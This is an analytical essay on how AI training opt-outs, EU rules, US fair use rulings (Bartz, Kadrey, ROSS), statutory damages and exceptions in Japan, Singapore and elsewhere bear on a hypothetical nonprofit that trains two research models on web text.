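On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a single way to refuse AI training. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes replacing the crawler's name in robots.txt with a token that stands for a purpose. A site owner could then refuse AI training in a few lines, without listing every company's crawler. Existing software could read the file because its format would stay the same.

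The proposal is not an official standard, and anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). An IETF working group has worked on AI preferences for nearly two years and has adopted two other drafts. One defines terms such as "AI training", and the other specifies how to express preferences in robots.txt. Cooper thinks Kelley's signal may become the usual method anyway, because the four companies dominate search and AI.

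Support for the signal is voluntary, as Abu-Fadel (2026) emphasises in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, and the companies are adopting it at different times. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement the signal "in the coming months" and to keep respecting existing rules for its crawlers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that use those tags will have to switch. Rijo also reports that Google will apply the signal when Gemini fetches pages to answer a question, although Kelley's draft concerns only training.

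With the signal, a nonprofit would no longer have to guess whether a rule against GPTBot also applied to its own crawler. But as Cooper describes it, a publisher that uses the signal opts out of AI training by all crawlers. A publisher that only wanted to keep out large companies could end up excluding researchers as well.

The European Commission has tried to compile a list of opt-out methods that developers should recognise. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project blog, says that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and the Commission postponed the second. The Commission was considering seven methods, including some that attach the opt-out to the work itself. These could solve the problem of republished articles, but according to the post, people can alter the attached metadata and websites routinely strip it out. The industry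 has an interest in cheaper rules, but this objection is sound.

Creative Commons proposes an EU standard and a registry of opt-outs. A registry that listed works as well as websites could help a team find republished text, but the team would still have to match its corpus against the entries.

### Models placed on the EU market

The AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy on opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. A company that trains a model in Virginia and offers it in France should therefore respect a French newspaper's opt-out, even if US law permits the copying. A developer could dispute this, because a preamble is not binding by itself. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models also commit to following robots.txt.

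The Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also generally excludes research on a model before it reaches the market. A university can therefore train and study a model internally without adopting an opt-out policy under the Act.

Publishing the weights makes the exemption less certain, because people who download them may have other purposes. But putting a model on the market requires commercial activity, and a nonprofit has a good argument that it isn't engaged in any if it posts its weights so that others can check an experiment and sells nothing connected with them. The argument would be weaker if it also sold access to the model or released it to promote a partner's product. An open-source licence exempts most developers from some documentation duties, but not from the requirements for a copyright policy and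 a public summary of training content.

The two-model study may be too small for these duties to apply at all. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines under which a model that can generate text normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and the 550 billion tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, the total is:

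6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

This is less than a quarter of the threshold, and each model could train on about 2.4 trillion tokens before reaching it. The threshold is only indicative, and falling below it would not affect the nonprofit's position under copyright law.

### How much text opt-outs remove

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented how quickly restrictions spread after AI companies announced their crawlers in 2023. It used archived copies of 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public corpora to trace changes since 2016. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) later checked the million most visited websites for crawler restrictions.

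| Date | Measure | Share restricted by robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Tokens in three public corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | About 1% |
| April 2024 | Tokens in the same corpora | 5–7% |
| January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu (Fan and colleagues) | 8% |
| August–September 2025 | Top million websites that fully block GPTBot (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 10.6% |
| August–September 2025 | Top thousand websites that fully block GPTBot | 25.2% |
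| August 2025 | Sampled FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024, from pages that now block Common Crawl | Over 20% |

These figures can't be read as a single trend because some measure shares of websites and others shares of text. The last row also covers only pages from popular domains, which block crawlers more often, so the rise from 8% to over 20% of FineWeb-Edu probably overstates the change in 2025. Still, restrictions clearly increased after 2023, and the largest sources of text are the most likely to have them. In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues found restrictions on 20–33% of tokens from the largest domains, up from less than 3% a year earlier.

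Opt-outs are also more common among reliable news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. A corpus that excludes the blocking sites could therefore contain a larger share of unreliable news. However, they found no fall in the educational quality of Common Crawl text, as scored by a language model.

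All these counts leave out terms of use. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricting crawling covered 45% of C4, one of the three corpora, and that these terms often disagreed with the same site's robots.txt file. Not all of these terms would be valid opt-outs. If only robots.txt counts, a European team loses perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its web text, but it could lose nearly half if courts also accept terms of use.

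### Training without the opted-out sites

To test whether losing text makes a model worse, Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used the full FineWeb-Edu corpus and another used the filtered version. Across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered model 42.8. A third model averaged 42.6 after the researchers also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

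The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. It scored 57.5 there, against 52.2 for the unfiltered model. Across the other nine tests, the unfiltered model was slightly ahead, averaging 41.4 against 41.1. Each corpus had only one training run, so differences this small could easily be chance. The best reading is that filtering caused no detectable loss of general ability.

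Every model in the experiment trained on the same number of tokens, so the mixture of text changed but the amount did not. These conditions resemble those of a nonprofit, which usually has more web text than it has the budget to train on. The same filter may hurt a frontier developer more if it wants all the good text it can find.

Specialised knowledge was a partial exception. The unfiltered model did better on facts from tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead it. In another experiment, the team took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. Including medical sites that had opted out raised its score on one biomedical test from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. In a version with much less training, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by only 0.6. The team did not test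 larger models, which absorb more detail and might show a bigger gap.

Among the 50 domains that lost the most documents, medical sites accounted for about 10 billion tokens and news sites for about 1 billion. A nonprofit that filtered out the same sites would lose more biomedical text than the overall figure of 8% suggests, which matters for research on hazardous biology.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) showed that a public research project can respect opt-outs at a much larger scale. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained fully open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The team fetched the robots.txt files still available in January 2025 for the million English-language domains and the million other domains that supplied the most text. It then applied these files to web pages collected between 2013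 and 2024, removing everything they blocked for AI crawlers. If a site had no available file, the team kept its text.

Applying opt-outs retroactively removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the resulting Apertus models came close to the best results of any fully open models on multilingual tests. They did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the results show that the approach is feasible but not whether filtering made the models worse. Some of the same researchers worked on both Apertus and the smaller experiments, so the two projects are not fully independent evidence.

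The Apertus team has also published its filtering tools, which makes compliance easier for others. A nonprofit could reuse them for the two-model study. But the tools check robots.txt, and a court that accepted ordinary terms of use as a valid opt-out might find this insufficient.

### The cost of checking

Opt-outs written in prose could reduce a small team's budget as well as its corpus. One of the European developers interviewed by Drabczyk and Tarkowski said that filtering out works with such notices would consume a significant part of the whole project's computing budget, which was meant for developing the model.

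A language model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, compared with about six to train on it. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to read every document once for opt-out notices would therefore take about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on the same text. A 1-billion-parameter model would reduce this to about 5% of that training compute, but would probably make more mistakes. Checking one page of terms per website would take much less compute, but would miss notices inside individual documents.

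Identifying opt-outs takes staff time as well as computing power, because some teams check notices by hand. One interviewee complained that there is "no standard formula" for a reservation, unlike the fixed wording of a pharmaceutical disclaimer. A notice on a document may contradict the robots.txt file of the site that hosts it, and older archives may not record where a text first appeared. Some teams rejected entire public corpora because the metadata was too poor to show the origin or copyright status of the contents.

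A large company faces the same rules but can spread the cost of lawyers and software over many models, while a nonprofit may pay that cost for a single experiment. According to Heise, the Hamburg court expects rightholders to supply a machine-readable notice and users to prove that they have respected it, so a research team also needs records of what it checked.

Some developers want a safe harbour for teams that follow a recognised procedure for finding opt-outs and document that they did so. This would suit nonprofits, which could budget for the procedure in advance. But if a team missed an author's valid notice, the author could be left without a remedy. A fairer version might protect the team from damages but still require it to remove the work from its corpus.

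### The rightholders' case

Rightholders can reply that they did not ask for this system. Article 4 lets others copy their work without permission or payment, and opting out is their only way to stop it under copyright law. Even *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, says the opt-out lets rightholders keep control of their work. That control is limited, because opting out after a model has been trained on a work does not undo the training.

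From the rightholders' point of view, strict rules about form are unfair. The photo agency in the LAION case had made its wishes clear to any human reader, but its notice failed because of its form. A freelance writer may not control the robots.txt file of the site that publishes their work. But a notice that software cannot reliably find gives little practical protection, so rightholders would also benefit from a common standard.

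They also complain that developers ignore the notices they do use. Creative Commons, which generally favours wide access to culture and research, agrees that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Measurements of compliance are more mixed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter rules. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that found only moderate compliance by AI crawlers, partly because some crawlers used the identities of others. Yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite Kim and colleagues and another study as evidence that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules.

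The complaint is therefore stronger against obscure or disguised crawlers than against those of the best-known companies. But a company can respect a block on its training crawler and still get the text another way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a chatbot fetches a page for a user and the company later trains on the conversation, the page may enter the training data despite the block.

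Opt-outs also let publishers sell access to their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers blocked popular AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, and attribute the exception to licensing agreements. A nonprofit that cannot afford a licence does not get this access.

Publishers can make exceptions for research projects. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that some Slovenian publishers agreed to supply text for GAMS, the country's open language model, and that some participants thought it would improve their public image. The Slovenian Press Agency provided its material in exchange for technical support. Such agreements are easier to reach for a national project in a small language than for a foreign nonprofit that needs text from thousands of English-language sites.

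## Fair use in the United States

A publisher's notice forbidding AI training matters much less under US copyright law than under Article 4. The United States has no general TDM exception, so it has no formal opt-out. Courts decide whether the copying was fair use, often years after it took place. The nonprofit in the two-model study would have a good fair use argument. But no US appeals court has ruled on training a generative model, and losing could cost the nonprofit more than it owns.

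### The four factors

The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* names scholarship and research among the purposes fair use can serve. Courts then weigh four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market

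A court can reach different conclusions about fair use for different copies of the same work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), the judge assessed the copies Anthropic used for training separately from those it kept in a central library. The nonprofit might therefore have to defend its training copies, its stored corpus and its published corpus one by one.

On the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. People publish web pages to inform, entertain or sell, while the nonprofit, which sells nothing, copies them to measure how a filter affects a model. But a research purpose is not always enough. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files, partly because publishers already offered a licence for photocopying.

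The second factor favours copying factual works over creative ones. A web corpus contains both, so the result would depend on who sued. The documents on the hazardous subject are mostly technical, which helps the nonprofit against a scientific publisher, but its position would be weaker against a novelist. Judges seldom treat this factor as decisive.

The nonprofit copies whole works, which normally counts against a user under the third factor, but courts accept this when the purpose requires it. In 2014 an appeals court allowed HathiTrust, a partnership of university libraries, to keep complete scans of millions of books so that people could search them. More recently, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to stop a company from publishing entire building standards that governments had adopted as law, because its fair use defence was likely to succeed, according to Stanford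 Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*.

HathiTrust is the closer precedent for the nonprofit's training copies and stored corpus, but it offers little support for publishing the corpus. HathiTrust's search results showed the public where a word appeared, without the surrounding text, whereas anyone who downloaded the nonprofit's corpus could read the articles in it. The standards case also offers weak support for publication, because it depended on the public's interest in reading the law.

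### Market harm in Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the fourth factor when they ruled on authors' claims two days apart in June 2025. Both found that training a language model on books was fair use in the case before them. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called Meta's use of thirteen authors' books "highly transformative".

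The authors feared that models would fill the market with competing books. Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces future competitors, and held that copyright does not protect authors against such competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more than a well-taught child. He thought market dilution could be a strong argument against AI training, but the authors had offered no useful evidence of it. Because Meta's use was so transformative, they "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*).

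Chhabria wrote that his ruling for Meta did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. On the public interest, he counted the model's help in creating new expression in Meta's favour but rejected the claim that having to pay for training text would harm the public, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

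Neither case concerned a noncommercial trainer, but the nonprofit should have a good fair use defense under both approaches. Alsup would not count competition as market harm if the competing text copies nobody's expression. Chhabria would, but a plaintiff would have to show that two small research models had reduced, or were likely to reduce, demand for its work. The nonprofit could also point to the public benefit of safety research.

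Both judges declined to treat lost fees for training licences as market harm. The objection to counting these fees, which Mass Law Blog calls circularity, is that every unpaid use means a lost fee. The same objection arises under the three-step test.

### Pirated books and the settlement

Anthropic and Meta had both downloaded books from pirate sites. Chhabria concluded that this did not defeat Meta's defence, because the downloads served the transformative purpose of training. Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and found it unfair. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* compares the rulings on this point.

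Alsup also suggested a stricter rule. He called piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copies were immediately put to a transformative use and then discarded, in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He did not need that rule to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept books it no longer planned to train on. But a research group that downloaded a pirated collection, trained on it once and deleted it could not be confident of winning before a judge who agreed with him. The nonprofit is safer with web pages that their owners offer to everyone, though its crawl will accidentally pick up some pirated text.

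Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims received final court approval in July 2026 and required the company to destroy the pirated files, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,100 each and ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

### The ROSS decision

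The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, a start-up whose legal research search engine competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judgments graded by relevance. The finished system answered questions by finding passages in about ten million copyright-free judgments, without generating any text of its own.

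On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete with their owner. ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, but according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court considered this at most a slight difference, since both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law.

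This part of the ruling does little to weaken the two-model study's fair use argument, because the study's purpose has nothing in common with that of a news site or a journal. Two other parts could weaken it more.

ROSS could have written its questions from the free judgments but found headnotes quicker to use, and the court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying". A plaintiff could similarly argue that the nonprofit didn't need to copy the plaintiff's work because it could have trained on openly licensed text. The nonprofit would answer that it is studying how filtering affects models trained on ordinary web text, which a different kind of corpus might not reveal. It should record that scientific reason before it starts copying.

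The court also accepted a kind of market harm that both California judges had rejected. As Mills reports, it found that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was developing rapidly, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to others. The company already trained its own AI products on them. If other courts extend this reasoning to web text, publishers who license their archives to AI companies will have evidence of a market. The nonprofit could reply that nobody sells a licence for a research corpus drawn from millions of sites. The Texaco case shows that this reply would be less convincing if publishers offered cheap research licences.

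Mills goes further and overstates the decision, presenting it as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That market was one of several considerations, and the court relied heavily on ROSS's plan to replace Westlaw. The judges also stressed that they were not deciding a case about generative AI, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

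None of these rulings would bind a federal court in Virginia, where the nonprofit might rent its machines. The Third Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in its region, and the California rulings bind no other judge.

### The Copyright Office on research

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training is more encouraging for researchers. It describes a spectrum of uses, where the most likely to be fair is noncommercial research that does not allow parts of the copied works to reappear in a model's output, and the least likely is copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available.

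The two-model study is close to the favourable end, but its open weights complicate the case. A company can filter a chatbot's answers to stop it from repeating an article, but the nonprofit cannot control what people do with a model on their own machines. It would have to reduce memorisation during training, for example by removing duplicate documents. Nonprofit status does not guarantee fair use either, because the Office looks at whether the use itself is commercial. The Office counts lost licence fees against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but not where licensing proves unworkable.

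Courts do not have to follow the report, and the Office published it shortly before the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings. The report's favourable view of noncommercial research would still be useful evidence that the nonprofit had acted reasonably.

### What losing could cost

ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled. While the case was pending, it had reason to hope for a better result. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the case without a trial. In 2025, in an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, he revised parts of that decision and ruled against ROSS. He still found that the second and third fair use factors favoured ROSS, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The appeals court disagreed about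 the third.

A defendant that cannot afford years of litigation may have to settle even if it would probably have won. Statutory damages increase the pressure to settle. A copyright owner can usually recover its actual losses and the infringer's profits, but in the nonprofit's case the losses might be only a small licence fee and the profits zero. If the work was registered in time, US law lets the owner choose statutory damages instead, which are set within a fixed range per work and require no proof of loss.

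Suppose a newspaper publisher shows that the corpus contains 10,000 of its articles, and that a court counts each as a separate registered work:

| Finding | Damages per work | Total for 10,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest award, for an innocent infringer | $200 | $2 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $7.5 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $300 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $1.5 billion |

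At 1,000 tokens each, these articles would make up about 0.002% of a 550-billion-token corpus. The study would have produced the same result without them. At the rate Anthropic paid per book, settling would cost about $31 million.

The award is per work, so putting an article in both corpora does not double it. The law also treats all parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated each daily issue of the newspaper as one work, and the articles came from 365 issues, the ordinary minimum would fall from $7.5 million to $273,750.

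Registration matters most because owners must generally register a work before the infringement starts, or within three months of publication, to claim statutory damages. Most people who write for the web never register their work, so the risk comes mainly from newspapers, book publishers and other professional rightholders. A nonprofit that publishes its corpus lets these potential plaintiffs search it for their own texts, which they cannot do when a company keeps its training data secret.

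A fair use defence also does not cover every claim. For example, it does not excuse breaking a technical lock, which Canadian news publishers accused Anthropic of doing in a suit they filed in October 2026, Mills reports.

### Relief for universities and libraries

Under section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025), a court must waive statutory damages if the infringer reasonably believed that the use was fair. The rule covers nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives, and their employees and agents acting within the scope of their employment. According to a legislative note in the U.S. Code (2007), the plaintiff should have to prove that the defendant lacked good faith.

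A university laboratory that trained on lawfully accessible text could cite the California rulings and the Copyright Office's report as reasonable grounds for believing that its use was fair. This would be harder if it used pirated books, given what Judge Alsup wrote about them.

An independent safety nonprofit probably falls outside this rule. It could argue that it is educational because it publishes its findings and trains young researchers, and US tax law often groups scientific and educational organisations together. But the legislative note describes the intended beneficiaries as teachers, librarians, archivists and public broadcasters, and the nonprofit institutions they belong to, and an organisation with no students does not obviously fit that description. One that maintained a public collection of datasets might have a stronger claim as an archive, but relying on that argument to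 plan a project would be risky.

Even for a university, the relief covers only infringement by reproducing a work. Publishing the corpus also distributes the works, so the university could still owe statutory damages for that. The relief also does not prevent a court from ordering the university to stop or from awarding the publisher damages for its actual losses.

State universities have a stronger protection because most of them count as part of the state, and the US Constitution generally prevents private parties from suing a state for money in federal court, where copyright cases are heard. Congress tried to remove this immunity in 1990, through a provision that appears as section 511 in the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010). The Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), a case about North Carolina's use of a filmmaker's footage, that Congress had lacked the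 power to do so.

A publisher can still ask a court to order the responsible university officials to stop infringing, and it can try to sue individual staff for damages. Private universities such as Stanford and MIT have no state immunity and would have to rely on the rule about reasonable belief.

### Three defendants, one claim

If a large AI company, a state university and a small nonprofit had all copied the same 10,000 articles, the newspaper publisher's claim would affect them very differently.

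| | Large AI company | State university | Small safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument on purpose and market | Transformative, but commercial and more likely to compete | Transformative and noncommercial | Transformative and noncommercial |
| Statutory damages if it loses | $7.5 million to $300 million, or more if wilful | Usually none, because of state immunity | The same range as the company |
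| Relief for a reasonable belief in fair use | No | Yes, for making copies | Probably not |
| Court order to stop | Possible | Possible, against officials | Possible |
| Means of defence | Can litigate for years or pay a large settlement | Can seek early dismissal of the damages claim | May have to settle or close |

The nonprofit has a better fair use argument than the company but is much less able to survive losing a lawsuit. Insurance and free legal help from a university clinic could reduce that risk, and publishers may see little point in suing a charity with no money. A funder or a cautious board may still refuse to approve the project, in which case the nonprofit will never test its defence in court.

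The nonprofit could reduce the risk by having a state university's staff assemble the corpus and train both models, while the nonprofit designs the experiment and analyses the results. The university would then make most of the copies under its immunity. That immunity would not extend to the nonprofit, which would need its own defence if it downloaded the corpus to check the filter or published the corpus under its own name.

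## Countries with exceptions open to everyone and countries with none

Statutes in Japan and Singapore settle much of what American developers have to argue in court. Both countries' exceptions apply regardless of who is training the model, and rightholders cannot opt out. Australia has refused to create an exception, while India and Brazil have drafted schemes under which many developers would pay. A nonprofit free to choose its country would look first at Japan and Singapore, though their exceptions suit the copying in the two-model study better than the publishing.

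### Japan's enjoyment test

Japan introduced its exception for data analysis in 2009, according to Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The current version, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, dates from 2018. It lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the listed examples of such use.

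The test is based on the idea that authors earn money from people who want to read, watch or listen to their work. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* quotes the official interpretation, under which "enjoyment" means satisfying a viewer's intellectual or mental desires through viewing the work or a similar act. Computing how often one word follows another in a poem does not satisfy anyone's desire to read it.

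Generative models complicate this, because a developer may train one so that its users can enjoy something close to the original. According to guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not apply if the developer has any such purpose, even alongside analysis. AXIES, a Japanese association for information technology in universities, lists examples from the guidance, including deliberately overtraining a model so that it produces works similar to its training data, and training on one creator's works to reproduce that creator's expression. The nonprofit in the two-model study has neither aim, since it wants to measure a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject and would prefer that its models not repeat anyone's article.

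Article 30-4 is also unusually broad. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that it covers commercial use, can cover giving works to third parties, and does not require lawful access. Its main limit is a proviso excluding uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use.

The clearest case under the proviso is copying a database that its owner sells for AI training, so the nonprofit could not copy a newspaper archive sold in that form without permission. Under the agency's guidance, getting around a website's block on AI crawlers may also fall within the proviso if there are signs that the owner plans to sell the content as a database. Rightholders in Japan therefore have something like a weak opt-out, but only if they sell their content as a database or appear to plan to. The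 agency's main view in the guidance is that market dilution by a large supply of machine-made works in a similar style does not by itself amount to unreasonable prejudice.

An expert council wrote this guidance, the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan", and published it in March 2024. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* says the aim was to address concerns "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate". The guidance is therefore good evidence of how officials interpret the law, but a judge could interpret the law differently.

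### Singapore's conditions

Singapore's exception covers "computational data analysis". Section 243 of its Copyright Act 2021, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Interpretation*, defines this to include using a work as an example of a type of information to improve a computer program. Section 244, the text of which is in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, lets a person make and keep copies on these conditions:

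- The person makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and uses the copy for nothing else.
- The person has lawful access to the source.
- The person supplies the copy to others only to verify the results, or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis.
- The source is not an infringing copy, unless the person did not know this or needs infringing copies for a purpose set out in regulations.

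The statute's only example of training is a program that learns to recognise images, so it was possible to argue that the exception did not cover generative AI. The Ministry of Law and IPOS, Singapore's intellectual property office, rejected that argument in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime* (2026). They say that the exception covers all machine learning, commercial or not, and that the rule against using copies for another purpose applies to training, not to later uses of the model. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026) also concludes that training appears to be covered, but no Singaporean court has yet considered the question.

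Website owners can do little to stop developers from training on their pages. The ministry and IPOS treat robots.txt as a voluntary protocol with no legal force. Lawyers told the Straits Times that developers may train on pages anyone can view for free, and one added that owners cannot exclude their published works even by stating that they object (Chee, 2026, *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them*). The nonprofit could therefore keep the medical sites that a European team respecting opt-outs would have to remove.

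Lawful access is the most disputed condition. According to an illustration in section 244, someone who breaches a database's terms of use does not have lawful access, but void terms do not count. A term that forbids computational data analysis is void. Many terms are less direct, such as those that allow only personal use or forbid access except through the site's own interface. The nonprofit could ignore such a term if a court saw it as an indirect ban on analysis, but if the term was enforceable, the nonprofit could lose the exception by breaching it.

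The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a statutory body that proposes legal reforms, examined this problem in a January report on the exception. According to the consultation paper, the Academy reasoned that breach of contract is a private wrong and does not make access "unlawful", which leaves the illustration at odds with case law. It also questioned whether breaking access controls makes access unlawful when doing so is not a crime. The consultation paper describes a proposal, citing the Academy's report for details, to replace the illustration on contracts with an express rule that anyone who obtained access in breach of a contract is deemed not to have lawful access.

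That rule would be clearer but stricter for the nonprofit. It cannot read the terms of the millions of sites its crawler visits, and breaching any binding and enforceable terms would take the pages they cover outside the exception. The Academy's report is more favorable to crawlers on another point, since the ministry and IPOS cite it in support of keeping technical safeguards voluntary, on the ground that technology changes faster than legislation.

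None of this is law yet. Parliament adopts the recommendations of about 40% of the Academy's reports, according to *Law Reform in Practice* by Yeong (2026), the Academy's chief executive. The consultation was due to end on 22 October 2026, although EconoTimes' *Singapore Reviews AI Copyright Rules as Artists Set Limits on Their Work* (2026) gives the closing date as 5 November.

Technical locks are a firmer barrier. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports that technology companies asked for permission to break access controls for computational data analysis, and that Singapore's government refused because this would undermine the requirement of lawful access. Japan may be more permissive. Wyber, who writes for the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21, lists it with Switzerland as a country where people can break locks for most research without asking anyone.

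### Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland

Wyber also names Israel, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, along with Japan, Singapore and the United States, as places where researchers can mine legally accessed works with industry partners. The legal basis differs greatly among them.

Since 2020, Article 24d of Switzerland's copyright act has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for scientific research when a technical process requires the copy. The article gives copyright owners no opt-out and does not exclude research by companies. The Swiss team behind Apertus still removed pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, which the article does not require.

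Israel relies on fair use. Its Ministry of Justice published an opinion in December 2022 that training on copyrighted works would usually be lawful, except when a model is trained only on one author's works to compete with that author. The opinion does not bind courts. South Korea and Taiwan also have fair use provisions, each with four factors close to the American ones. A nonprofit in any of these three places would have a good fair use argument, as it would in the United States, but a court would still have to accept it.

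Wyber is too optimistic in claiming that researchers in Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States can share digitised material in machine learning projects "without fear". Singapore's section 244 allows sharing only for verification and collaborative research, and in the fair use countries a judge decides whether sharing is lawful.

### Countries that prefer permission or payment

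Australia considered a text and data mining exception more than a decade ago but did not adopt one. *Data and text mining*, part of an Australian Law Reform Commission inquiry, records a submission from Burrell and others arguing that treating works as mere data does not compete with the originals and should fall outside the owner's rights. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of an exception again in August 2025. After strong opposition from writers, musicians and publishers, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out on 26 October 2025. The government asked an advisory group to look at licensing instead, including a possible paid collective scheme.

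An Australian researcher can still rely on fair dealing for research or study, which is narrower than fair use because it covers only listed purposes. Whether the dealing is fair depends partly on how much of the work the researcher copies and whether the work can be bought at an ordinary commercial price. Relying on this provision to copy millions of whole pages would be risky, since people usually associate it with photocopying a chapter. Singapore's Ministry of Law and IPOS regard Australia as the most restrictive of the jurisdictions they compare, partly because it sets a relatively low threshold for infringement.

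In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties, set as a share of revenue, once they commercialised their systems. A single body would collect the royalties and distribute them to creators through their organisations.

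Until India enacts something like this, Section 52 of its existing Copyright Act applies, which allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Whether this covers training was still an open question in June 2026, when the legal news site Live Law published *Can AI Companies Rely On Section 52 Of Copyright Act* (Naidu, 2026). A nonprofit that publishes its models would find it especially hard to describe its use as private or personal.

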